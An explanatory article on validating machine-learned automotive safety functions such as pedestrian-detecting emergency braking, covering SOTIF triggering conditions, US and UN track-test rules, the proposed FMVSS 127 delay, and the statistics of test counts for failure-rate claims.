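# Testing AI-driven safety functions for rare triggering conditions

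## Safety functions, demands and triggering conditions

A safety function is a function of a machine that acts to prevent or reduce harm when a dangerous situation arises. Examples are automatic emergency braking in a car and the guard that stops a press when a hand comes too close. A demand is a situation in which the function should act. Between demands the function should do nothing, which for an emergency brake means nearly the whole life of the car. Engineers used to write the rule for recognising a demand, typically as a limit on a measured quantity such as distance or speed. When the function has to recognise a person in a camera image, nobody knows how to write that rule well, so manufacturers train a model on examples instead.

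Suppose a car is driving along a country road at dusk, and a pedestrian in a dark coat steps out from the verge without the driver noticing. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the design and full safety argument of SMIRK, a braking system for roughly this situation. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle, but its parts are easy to follow.

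A radar detects an object ahead, and software computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If that time falls below four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the detector, a neural network that draws boxes around possible pedestrians and gives each box a confidence score. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a standing pedestrian four seconds ahead is about 78 metres away, which leaves time for about 40 images at ten a second. When the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network compares the image with the training images and flags anything unlike them, and a few hand-written rules reject physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. A final module combines the results, and the car brakes at full power if the confidence is above a set value, the decision threshold.

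Any of these stages can keep the car from braking. At dusk the radar probably works as well as it does at noon, but the detector's score for a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge may fall below the threshold. Borg and colleagues added the comparison with the training images so that the car would not brake for things that merely resemble pedestrians, but they built the system for clear daylight. An image of a real pedestrian at dusk may differ enough from the training images that the comparison prevents braking.

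### Four outcomes

| | The function acts | The function stays inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** (a pedestrian is about to be hit) | Correct action: the car stops, or hits the pedestrian at a lower speed | Miss: the car hits the pedestrian at up to full speed. Action that comes too late or too weakly also counts as a miss |
| **No demand** (a shadow, a road sign, an empty road) | False activation: the car brakes hard for nothing, and the car behind may run into it | Correct inaction: the journey continues |

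SMIRK's top-level requirement, that the system shall brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, covers every case in the table. Either half would be trivial to meet alone, because a system that never brakes has no false activations and one that brakes at every radar echo will seldom miss a pedestrian.

In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated unnecessary braking as somewhat less severe, though possibly fatal, and very hard to control, since the driver has no chance to counteract it. The controllability rating for misses looks optimistic, because emergency braking matters most when the driver has not braked, and a pedestrian who is hard to pick out in a camera image at dusk may also be hard to see through the windscreen.

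Correct inaction is by far the most common outcome, but it is hard to count. An image of an empty road has no definite number of places where the detector correctly reported nothing, so the usual false-positive rate has no denominator. The SMIRK team therefore counted false positives per image.

### Demands and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles, defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The triggering condition is whatever about the sign and its surroundings led to the mistake. The example involves no demand, unlike the everyday case in which a pedestrian in the road "triggers" the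 brakes.

In the dusk case, the pedestrian is the demand, which should activate the function. The fading light and dark coat are the triggering condition, which exposes a weakness in the detector. A false activation needs only a triggering condition, so it can happen on any kilometre of driving. A miss also needs a demand, so a fleet can drive a long way in poor light without showing how the system would respond to a pedestrian there.

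Either the demand or the triggering condition can be rare. In an invented example, a car faces an imminent collision with a pedestrian once every 200,000 km, and 2 per cent of its driving is in difficult dusk light. If the two are independent, they coincide once every 10 million km. They may well not be independent, since people walk home at dusk in winter, in which case they could coincide much more often. A rare demand combined with a rare condition is the hardest case to test, because ordinary driving provides almost no examples.

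It also supplies almost none for training. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) at the supplier Bosch point out that a detector may perform worse on classes that seldom appear in its data, and that rare events of high severity can matter as much for safety as frequent events of low severity. They add that a rare case is not always difficult, even if nothing like it appeared during development. For example, the detector may easily detect a pedestrian in a carnival costume at noon.

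Developers can also limit their safety claims to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to function. ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified". SMIRK's ODD covers only rural asphalt roads with clear markings, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. Dusk is outside this ODD, so failing to detect a pedestrian at dusk would not contradict the published safety case, although it would still be dangerous on a real road. ISO treats a driver's use of an automated system outside the ODD in the manual as misuse, but this misuse can itself be a triggering condition if the manufacturer could reasonably foresee it.

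Abrecht and colleagues argue that an ODD can only describe conditions coarsely, in human terms such as weather, time of day and road type. But the detector works on pixels, and two images within the ODD that both fit "clear daytime" can differ in countless ways that no specification covers.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 links these ideas in a causal chain that starts with a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness either of specification (such as a missing requirement to handle an uncommon road sign) or of performance (such as a sensor whose range is too short or a classifier that is too inaccurate). The insufficiency can have no effect for years. When a triggering condition activates it in one element of the system, that element produces a wrong output, which can lead to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. For the pedestrian at dusk, the insufficiency is the detector's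 poor performance in low contrast, the triggering condition is the light and the coat, the wrong output is a score below the threshold, and the hazardous behaviour is that the car drives on.

Harm also requires that someone is in a position to suffer it and that no one brings the situation under control in time. ISO gives the example of a highway assistant with a camera that monitors the driver's attention. One triggering condition leads the car onto a wrong path, and a second stops the camera from recognising that the driver is inattentive. Harm follows only if both conditions occur while the driver is inattentive. Testing each part in ordinary circumstances would be unlikely to reveal this combination.

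The standard also separates an insufficiency that leads to hazardous behaviour by itself from one that does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements. In SMIRK, every stage has to give a positive result before the car brakes, so one weak stage is enough to cause a miss, whereas a false activation happens only if the detector and the later checks all fail. Adding another check would reduce false activations but create another way to miss.

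ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas: known and not hazardous, known and hazardous, unknown and hazardous, and unknown and not hazardous (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). Safety work targets the two hazardous areas. If the car fails at dusk and nobody at the manufacturer has tried it then, the scenario is unknown and hazardous. A test drive that exposes the failure makes it known. The manufacturer can then make the scenario safe with a better detector, or restrict the function so that it isn't used at dusk. Developers can write tests for known hazards and count the passes. They can search for unknown ones, but must then estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario that the search did not find. The standard also calls for field monitoring after release, when some of those scenarios will turn up.

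This differs from a component fault. ISO 26262, the older standard on functional safety, deals with malfunctions such as a broken connection, a failing chip or a coding error. It assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. At dusk, SMIRK's camera, wiring and software could all be free of faults. Replacing the camera with another of the same type would change nothing, and no diagnostic routine would report an error. ISO acknowledges that one could regard such insufficiencies as systematic faults, but the measures against them are different.

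The two standards also treat rarity differently, which makes ISO 21448 better suited to rare conditions. ISO 26262 grades a hazard by severity, controllability and exposure (how often the relevant situation arises), so a hazard in a rare situation can fall below the lowest safety grade. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hands-off driving, in which the software locates a car on a motorway when it is on a road beside it, and the system invites the driver to let go of the wheel. Because exposure is low and the driver is formally responsible, the hazard receives no safety grade under ISO 26262. In the paper's application of ISO 21448, severity and controllability ratings above zero are enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk.

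A third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers functions that contain a trained model. ISO published it in December 2024. It tailors the two older standards to AI and adds, among other things, a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a life cycle for AI safety, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on datasets, verification and monitoring in operation. It leaves the analysis of vehicle hazards to the older standards. According to its introduction, detailed requirements that would secure an acceptably low risk are not possible because the field is moving so fast and its uses are so varied. Each project therefore has to build its own argument that the risk is acceptably low. ISO has had the document marked for revision since February 2026.

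### Why a learned function is harder to test

A safety function might follow a written rule, such as braking when the time to collision is below two seconds. A tester who finds that it works at 1.9 and 0.5 seconds can read the code and see that it also works at 1.2. The useful tests are those near the two-second boundary, which is given in the specification.

A trained detector has no such line for the tester to read. Its developers choose the data, the architecture and the measure of error, and its behaviour emerges from training. If it detects the pedestrian at noon and again half an hour before sunset, nothing in its specification guarantees that it will detect the same pedestrian at four in the afternoon. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) attributes this problem to the models' strong nonlinearity, which lets them fit almost any relation between input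 and output but also means that a slight change in input can change the output a great deal. Abrecht and colleagues cite a network that labelled a picture of a monkey as a person after someone pasted a guitar over it. They also describe this brittleness over time, with objects dropping in and out of detection across nearly identical video frames.

Two networks can score equally well on the measure that guided their training and still have quite different weaknesses. An average over a large test set can hide these differences, especially if most of the images are easy.

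Strictly, a passed test is evidence about only one version of a model, and retraining produces a new version. When a programmer corrects one branch of a written rule, a reviewer can usually trace what else depends on it, but when a team adds several thousand dusk images and retrains a detector, the new parameters affect its response to every image, including those taken at noon. Abrecht and colleagues warn that extra data for under-represented cases may affect performance on others, and that training against deliberately misleading images can reduce performance on normal ones. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, revalidation and re-approval, and Abbaspour and colleagues read the document as requiring approval of any modified AI system before it returns to the road.

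Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open road, where no developer can foresee every situation, and that a system written entirely by hand would face it too. This seems right about unknown conditions, since a programmer who never thought of a pedestrian pushing a wardrobe on a trolley would not have written a rule for one. A trained model adds uncertainty about conditions that lie between those the developers thought of and tested.

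### Decision threshold and acceptance limit

People in this field use the word "threshold" for two numbers that should not be confused. The decision threshold is the score above which the function brakes the car. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false activations. The acceptance limit is the largest error rate, or the lowest performance, with which the function passes validation. Changing it affects whether the developers may release the function, but not how the car behaves.

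Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of a decision threshold and an acceptance limit for the software that checks whether a car is inside its permitted domain. The software computes a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below the decision threshold of 0.80, the system has 100 milliseconds to alert the driver and begin slowing down. The acceptance limit is one undesired event per million kilometres. If validation shows a higher rate, the developers might raise the threshold to 0.85 and measure again. The figures are illustrative and not based on road tests, but they show that the threshold and the limit are different kinds of number. The confidence score has no unit, and nobody can calculate the rate of undesired events per kilometre from it without testing.

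Raising a threshold can make a system more or less cautious, depending on the function. In the domain check, a higher threshold returns control to the driver sooner. In emergency braking, it makes the car brake less readily, which reduces false activations but increases the risk of hitting a pedestrian.

Acceptance limits exist at several levels. For the vehicle, ISO uses an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a stated number of kilometres, and a validation target for showing that the criterion is met, such as an endurance run of a stated length without hazardous behaviour. For the detector, Borg and colleagues allow a false-negative rate of at most 7 per cent within 50 metres and require 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres. They took the 93 per cent figure from a worked example in University of York guidance, not from an analysis of accident risk, and then checked it in their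 own tests.

The relation between a limit on the detector and a limit on the vehicle is not obvious. The detector receives ten images a second and can recover from a single miss, so a 7 per cent miss rate over images does not mean that 7 pedestrians in 100 go unprotected. But if the misses fall mostly on the same few people, such as those in dark coats at dusk, the rate over images could seem acceptable even though the car fails those people every time. The SMIRK team partly guards against this with a separate limit on sequences. In 99 per cent of runs of five consecutive images, the detector may miss any given pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image.

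ISO/PAS 8800 does not close the gap, because it assumes that somebody has already broken the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into measurable targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points this out and disputes the assumption for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under limited conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. Nolte and colleagues likewise call for further work to connect the vehicle's criterion to the component's targets. Without that connection, we can't tell how often the car would hit someone, even if a detector meets all of its own limits.

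## Tests that the function acts when it should and stays inactive when it should

A track test evaluates the whole car, so testers don't need to know how the detector's performance affects the vehicle's behaviour. An expected-activation test presents a situation that requires the function to act and checks that it acts in time and strongly enough. For example, a tester drives the car towards a dummy to see whether it stops. A non-activation test presents a harmless situation and checks that the function does not apply the brakes.

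The US standard for automatic emergency braking includes both kinds of test. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), for cars and light trucks up to 4,536 kg. NHTSA estimated in the final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 non-fatal injuries a year. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the tests are the same whether a trained model or a written rule recognises the pedestrian.

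### One run towards a stopped car

The full procedure is in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online edition of the federal text. The tester puts a dummy car in the middle of the lane on a straight, dry track in daylight and chooses any speed from 10 to 80 km/h. The controlled part of the run begins at a distance, or headway, that gives five seconds to collision:

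L₀ = 5 s × (speed of the test car − speed of the lead car)

In tests with a stationary dummy, the driver has to hold the speed within 1.6 km/h and stay within 0.3 metres of the planned line, starting 111 metres from the dummy at 80 km/h and 14 metres from it at 10 km/h. These limits keep careless driving from determining the result.

The car must then warn the driver with a sound and a red symbol. After the warning, the test driver releases the accelerator within half a second and does not touch the brake. The run ends when the car stops short of the dummy or hits it. Any contact is a failure, even if the car has slowed from 80 km/h to 10 km/h and so lost more than 98 per cent of its kinetic energy.

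A car braking at 9 m/s², close to the limit of the dry surface, needs about 27 metres to stop from 80 km/h, so it must start braking about 1.2 seconds before the predicted collision. The sensors and software have nearly four seconds to reach a decision, in good light and with nothing else near the lane. The difficulty is mostly in establishing early enough, and with enough confidence, that full braking is needed.

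Another set of runs, at 70 to 100 km/h, covers drivers who brake too gently. One second after the warning, the tester brakes just hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (four-tenths of the acceleration of gravity), and the function has to supply the remaining braking. If the warning comes three seconds before the collision at 100 km/h, the car has about 56 metres left when the tester brakes and needs to slow at roughly 0.7 g to stop in that distance.

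The standard repeats the test with a lead car moving at 20 km/h and with one that brakes. In the braking case, both cars travel at 50 or 80 km/h, the gap is between 12 and 40 metres, and the lead car slows at 0.3 to 0.5 g. At the shortest gap and higher speed, 12 metres at 80 km/h, the test car is about half a second behind the lead car.

The tester selects most of these values from ranges. A car that stops from 40, 60 and 80 km/h but not from 53 does not comply. Ranges are much better than a short list of fixed speeds for testing a learned function, because a function that succeeds at two speeds may still fail at a speed between them.

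### Pedestrians by day and in the dark

In the pedestrian tests, the controlled approach begins four seconds before the car would hit a mannequin whose legs move when it walks. The car must again give a warning and avoid all contact.

| What the pedestrian does | Speed of the car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right at 5 km/h, into the path of the middle of the car | 10–60 km/h | Daylight; dark with lower beams; dark with upper beams |
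| Crosses from the right at 5 km/h, into the path of the car's right-hand quarter | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Crosses from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| A child crosses from the right at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
| Stands in the car's path, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Daylight; dark with lower beams; dark with upper beams |
| Walks ahead of the car at 5 km/h in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | Daylight; dark with lower beams; dark with upper beams |

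The scenario with the hidden child gives the function the least time to react. At the closest permitted spacing, the parked cars are 2.2 metres to the right of the test car's centreline. A child walking at 5 km/h covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds, while a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres. The car needs about 11 of those metres to stop, so the function has roughly 0.8 seconds to detect the child, decide and build up brake pressure. The SMIRK detector runs at ten images a second in the simulator, so it would get about eight images in that time.

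NHTSA included the dark tests because 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The agency defines daylight as at least 2,000 lux on the road surface and darkness as at most 0.2 lux, without counting the car's own lights. The tests don't cover the light levels in between, which include dusk, dawn and most streets with lamps. A trained detector that passes at noon and in near-total darkness may still fail at those levels, so a car could pass every test in the table and still miss the pedestrian in a dark coat on a country road at dusk.

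### Two tests that the car does not brake

Both non-activation tests take place in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which road crews use to cover open trenches. The plate measures 2.4 by 3.7 metres, is 25 millimetres thick and lies flat in the lane. Steel reflects radar strongly, and a radar that measures height poorly may not distinguish the plate from an obstacle standing in the lane.

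In the other test, the car drives between two stationary dummy cars with 4.5 metres between their nearest front wheels. A car 1.9 metres wide has about 1.3 metres to spare on each side. The sensors detect both dummies, and the function has to determine that neither is in the car's path.

The tester makes each run with and without manual braking. In the runs with manual braking, the driver releases the accelerator 2.1 seconds before reaching the plate or the gap and applies the brake 1.1 seconds before reaching it. These runs check that ordinary braking does not trigger the function.

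The car fails if its peak braking is 0.25 g or more above what the driver's braking alone would produce. A car could therefore brake at 0.2 g for two seconds as it nears the plate, lose 14 km/h and still pass. The test sets no limit on false warnings, and the procedure includes instructions for the test driver if one sounds.

The standard tests activation far more thoroughly than false activation. It covers twelve combinations of scenario and lighting for pedestrians alone, each over a range of speeds, but its false-activation tests use only two objects at one speed. No run includes a pedestrian who stands on the verge, or who walks towards the kerb and stops. A manufacturer could therefore make a detector brake much more readily, improve its chances in every pedestrian test and do no worse in the false-activation tests, provided that the detector doesn't respond to steel plates and gaps.

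A related problem is that the standard requires braking when a collision is "imminent" but doesn't define the word. The missing definition causes no trouble in track tests, because the tester has arranged the collision. On the road, however, the meaning of "imminent" determines which situations count as a demand. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, manufacturers' early requests to NHTSA included a better definition of the word.

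### Permitted failures and paperwork

During the rulemaking, NHTSA considered letting a car fail an occasional run and still comply, and letting manufacturers submit documentation of their development process in place of the false-activation tests. It adopted neither idea, so the standard allows no failed runs and keeps both track tests.

UN Regulation No. 152, which governs emergency braking in cars and vans in Europe and many other countries, allowed some failed runs and some collisions in its texts of the early 2020s. Testers run each combination of scenario, speed and load twice. If one run fails, they may repeat it once, and the combination passes if the repeat succeeds. Failed runs may not exceed 10 per cent of the total in either the car or the pedestrian category, and the manufacturer and the testing service must look for the cause of each failure. A passenger car approaching a stationary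 car at 60 km/h may hit it at up to 35 km/h.

The repeat rule is less lenient than it looks. Compared with a single run, it raises the chance of passing for a car that rarely fails but lowers it for one that often fails. If runs are independent and a car succeeds in each with probability s, it passes one combination with probability s²(3 − 2s). A car that succeeds 95 per cent of the time therefore passes with a probability of 99 per cent, while one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time passes with a probability of 22 per cent. The US rule makes no allowance for an occasional failure, so a manufacturer who wants to be safe from a bad result in a government test has to build in a margin. Under either rule, a handful of passed runs provides little information about how often the function would fail on the road.

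What I would call the weakness of the repeat rule in most reports on testing is that it treats a failure as noise.

A failed run may be the only sign that a learned function has a real weakness, such as trouble with one angle of light, so looking for the cause matters more than repeating the run.

For false braking, the UN regulation relies largely on documents, which NHTSA declined to accept as a substitute for track tests. The manufacturer has to show the testing service how the design avoids braking without reason, including in listed situations such as a bend with a guardrail and a stationary object. Documents can cover far more situations than two track tests can, but their value depends on how much the assessor sees and understands. An assessor can learn less from reading about a trained detector than from reading a written rule.

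### What the test conditions leave out

The standard's tests cover only a narrow set of environmental conditions. The right-hand column below gives plausible mechanisms by which the missing conditions could cause a failure. The standard does not discuss these mechanisms.

| Condition on the track | What is missing | How it could become a triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| No rain, snow, fog, smoke or ash | Bad weather | Drops and haze blur the image and lower the contrast of a pedestrian |
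| No driving towards or away from a sun that is less than 15° above the horizon and within 25° of the car's line | Low sun ahead or behind | Glare washes out part of the image; long shadows resemble objects |
| No bridges, gantries or signs overhead | Underpasses and motorway signs | A radar echo from above looks like a stopped vehicle |
| Dry, even surface with a slope of at most 1 per cent | Bumps, dips, debris and hills | The car pitches, and the camera misjudges distance |
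| Clean sensors | Dirt, ice and insects | Part of the view disappears |
| No other objects within 7.4 metres of the path | Parked cars, hedges and crowds | A pedestrian merges with the background |

There are good reasons for most of this. US law requires safety standards to be practicable and to use objective terms. If a manufacturer certifies a car and a government laboratory then fails it, both need to be able to repeat the run and get the same result. Testers cannot reproduce a natural rain shower exactly, and the sun moves several degrees while they reset the dummy. Rain also lengthens the stopping distance, so a collision on a wet track could be caused by the tyres as easily as by the detector.

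But a test that excludes variation can't measure how sensitive the function is to it. Each row of the table describes ordinary driving conditions, some of which have reportedly caused false braking. Truck drivers told regulators of false braking for overpass shadows and for guardrails on bends, according to *NHTSA*, a report in the trucking magazine Land Line. The test includes neither condition, because the track has no overpasses and the test car never drives round a bend.

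The function must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including poor performance caused by an obstructed sensor, and light a warning lamp when it can no longer meet the requirements. This helps when mud covers a lens, but not when the detector gives a pedestrian in low sun a poor score even though every part is working.

A regulator can narrow the gap by writing requirements that cover more than its tests. The eCFR requires automatic braking in response to other vehicles to work up to 145 km/h, although the no-contact tests stop at 100 km/h. Above 100 km/h, the car must brake but need not avoid the collision. This prevents a manufacturer from switching the function off just above the highest tested speed. The requirement doesn't extend to other weather, because it applies only under the test conditions. The UN regulation allows performance to decline outside its listed conditions,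 but the system may not switch itself off or drastically change its strategy there. Such a requirement gives an authority grounds to object to a car that behaves well only on a test track, though a breach is harder to prove than a collision with a test dummy.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for buyers, has more freedom to vary its tests because it cannot keep a car off the market. For several years it has asked manufacturers to predict a car's results across a grid of speeds and impact points, and its laboratories have checked a random sample. Manufacturers lose points if their predictions are better than the measured results. The 2026 protocols add robustness checks, in which testers vary the conditions around a standard scenario. These checks are useful for learned functions because a brittle detector typically scores well in one scenario and much worse after a small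 change.

### The proposal to delay the US standard

Major manufacturers must comply with FMVSS 127 from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts a final rule. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication in the Federal Register to comment. The proposal would also clarify the tolerances on test speed and add a procedure for checking that the system detects malfunctions.

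NHTSA cites as its reason preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no pass rates, so readers can't tell whether most cars fail narrowly or a few fail badly. In 2024 the agency had sounded more confident, reporting that many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided both the dummy car and the mannequin, even above the test speeds of the time. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since success by many cars in some tests doesn't show that every car would succeed in every run, as a standard with no permitted failures requires.

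According to Land Line, the agency also expressed concern in the notice that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles by 2029 and so could not sell them.

After manufacturers petitioned for changes to the standard, NHTSA made small corrections in November 2024, including one to the test with the hidden pedestrian, and denied the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade association, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the following month (National Law Review, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

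The association welcomed the proposed delay. Its head, John Bozzella, argued that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and might push some models off the market, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story in French translation on Boursorama. The association considers it unrealistic to require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 100 km/h.

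This complaint reflects a real trade-off, because braking earlier causes more false activations. To avoid a collision, a car braking at 9 m/s² has to start about 0.8 seconds before it would hit the obstacle at 50 km/h, but 1.5 seconds before at 100 km/h. At the higher speed, an attentive driver may still intend to steer round the obstacle, and the function has to brake before it can detect whether the driver will. The argument is weaker above 80 km/h, however, because the standard includes only test runs in which the driver is already braking, and that is decent evidence that the driver sees the danger too.

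Safety groups want NHTSA to keep the original compliance date. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, points out that 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of emergency braking, and asks NHTSA not to weaken the requirements. The National Consumers League (2026) also objected. The 90 per cent figure shows that manufacturers can fit the equipment, but not that the equipment can pass these tests. NHTSA justified the standard in 2024 partly by arguing that the industry's voluntary commitment covered only low speeds. Pass rates by speed and lighting would do more to settle the dispute than either side's statement. NHTSA has asked for performance data, including data on false braking.

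### Adapting the tests to a learned function

A developer can keep the controlled approach and clear pass criterion of these runs but choose the cases differently.

The US standard already lets the tester pick a speed from a range. A test plan for a learned function can do the same for everything that might affect the detector, such as the light level, the pedestrian's clothing and height, the angle of approach, and the background. Testing every combination of five values for each of six parameters would take 15,625 runs. Drawing all six at random for each of 200 runs gives 200 different values of every continuous parameter and produces combinations that nobody would have thought to specify. The team should fix the ranges and the method of drawing before the first run, and record every draw so that it can repeat a failure. It can draw more cases from the difficult end, such as light between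 0.2 and 2,000 lux, but it should not then treat the resulting failure rate as the rate on the road.

Randomly drawn test cases are less useful if the developers know them in advance. The dimensions of the steel plate are public, so a team could add thousands of images of that exact plate to its training data. The car would pass, but the result would reveal little about how it handles manhole covers, metal bridge joints or a crushed drinks can. Manufacturers can fairly expect to know what the law requires of them, so one solution is to publish the ranges and the pass criterion but keep the drawn cases secret until the test. Once a team has seen which cases failed and retrained on something similar, those cases belong with the development data, and the next release needs new ones.

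Pairs of cases address the imbalance between activation and non-activation tests. For each demand, the tester builds a harmless version that is otherwise as similar as possible. The standard happens to include a similar pair, since the run between two dummy cars uses the same kind of object as the run towards a stopped car, moved out of the lane. For pedestrians, the tester could repeat the hidden-child run with the parked cars but no child, or with a child who stays on the pavement. The function passes the pair only if it brakes for the child in the road and not in the harmless version. If it brakes in neither, it has missed the child, and if it brakes in both, the detector may have learned to react to the gap between parked cars.

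Both members of a pair should share the same triggering condition, so that a demand at dusk is matched with a near-copy at dusk. Without the dusk near-copy, a function that brakes for anything in dim light would appear to perform well. The near-copy also has to be clearly harmless. A child who runs to the kerb and stops at the last moment would make a careful driver brake, so testers should not count braking there as a false activation. They can record such borderline cases without scoring them.

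FMVSS 127 sets requirements for vehicles as manufactured and has no procedure for retesting after a software update. Retraining can alter the response to any image, so earlier passes are weak evidence about the retrained version. After each update, a team can rerun a fixed set of old cases, including every past failure, and add a fresh random draw. It should compare results on the fixed set case by case, because a new version that fixes six misses and introduces six others has the same total as the old one, and the new misses may all involve the same kind of pedestrian. The team also needs to rerun the harmless scenes that closely resemble the dangerous ones, since the easiest way to fix a miss is to make the car brake more readily at everything.

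## How many tests support a claimed failure rate

Suppose a car passes all 20 expected-activation tests. A function that misses one demand in ten would also pass all 20 about 12 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a miss rate of 10 per cent. Passing more tests without a miss rules out lower rates, and a short calculation gives the number needed.

### Passes without a failure

Let p be the probability that the function misses a demand. Assume that p is the same in every test and that one result has no influence on another. The probability of n passes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The team sets p to its acceptance limit and chooses a small risk δ of passing a function that is no better than the limit. It needs enough tests that

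(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln δ. Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln δ is −2.996. A failure rate limit of 10 per cent requires 2.996 / 0.1054 = 28.4 passing tests, which rounds up to 29. A limit of 1 per cent requires 299 and a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995. For small p, dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same number.

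Rearranged, the formula gives the highest miss rate still compatible with n passes in n tests, which is 1 − δ^(1/n). With δ = 0.05, five passes out of five are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 45 per cent. The two clean runs that satisfy UN Regulation No. 152 for one combination of scenario, speed and load are compatible with a miss rate of up to 78 per cent.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 per cent confidence in a bound means that, if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound, because calculating that probability requires some view of the function from before the tests.

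A function that meets the limit can also easily fail the test. One with a miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 tests without a miss. To have a 95 per cent chance, it needs a miss rate of about 0.017 per cent, nearly sixty times lower than the limit.

### When a test fails

A team can plan for a miss by running more tests. If it allows one, the condition becomes

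(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ δ

where the second term is the probability of exactly one miss. The table gives the number of tests for 95 per cent confidence.

| Limit on the miss rate | No misses allowed | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The team has to choose the column before it starts testing. If it plans 299 tests, sees one miss and then carries on to 473, it gives the function a second chance to pass. For a function exactly at the 1 per cent limit, this raises the risk of acceptance from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) rules out such extensions for this reason. Restarting the 299 tests with an unchanged function is worse, since a function at the limit has a 40 per cent chance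 of passing at least once in ten attempts.

If the team repairs the function, the test count for the new version starts from zero. ISO (2019), in the forerunner of today's ISO 21448, warns that after an early problem the remaining testing may have to be longer than a complete restart. In the table, for example, a team that has a miss on the twentieth test and can't show that its repair worked needs 453 more tests to reach 473, compared with 299 for a fresh start.

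Sequential tests are designed for checking results as they arrive, so they avoid the restarts. Betschinske and colleagues examined the best-known one, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, for road driving. With a 1 per cent risk of accepting a bad system, it can finish sooner than a run without events only if the team tolerates a more than about 92 per cent chance of rejecting a system that meets the test's own target. The test is more useful when several events occur, because the team can continue without starting again.

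### Misses per demand, false activations per kilometre

A miss can occur only on a demand, when the function should activate, so it is natural to count misses per demand. False activations can happen on any stretch of road, which makes a rate per kilometre or per hour more natural for them.

If false activations occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in τ kilometres is e^(−λτ), and the required distance is

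τ ≥ −ln δ / λ

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a function activates falsely no more than once per million kilometres, testers need to drive about 3 million kilometres without a false activation. At an average of 50 km/h, that takes 60,000 hours, or 75 days for a hundred cars that each drive eight hours a day.

The same 3 million kilometres provide little evidence about misses. In the invented example from the first section, a car faces an imminent collision with a pedestrian once every 200,000 km. The fleet would meet about 15 such demands, and 15 successes would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 18 per cent. Collecting 299 demands would take about 60 million kilometres, and more if the test drivers brake early enough to prevent some of them.

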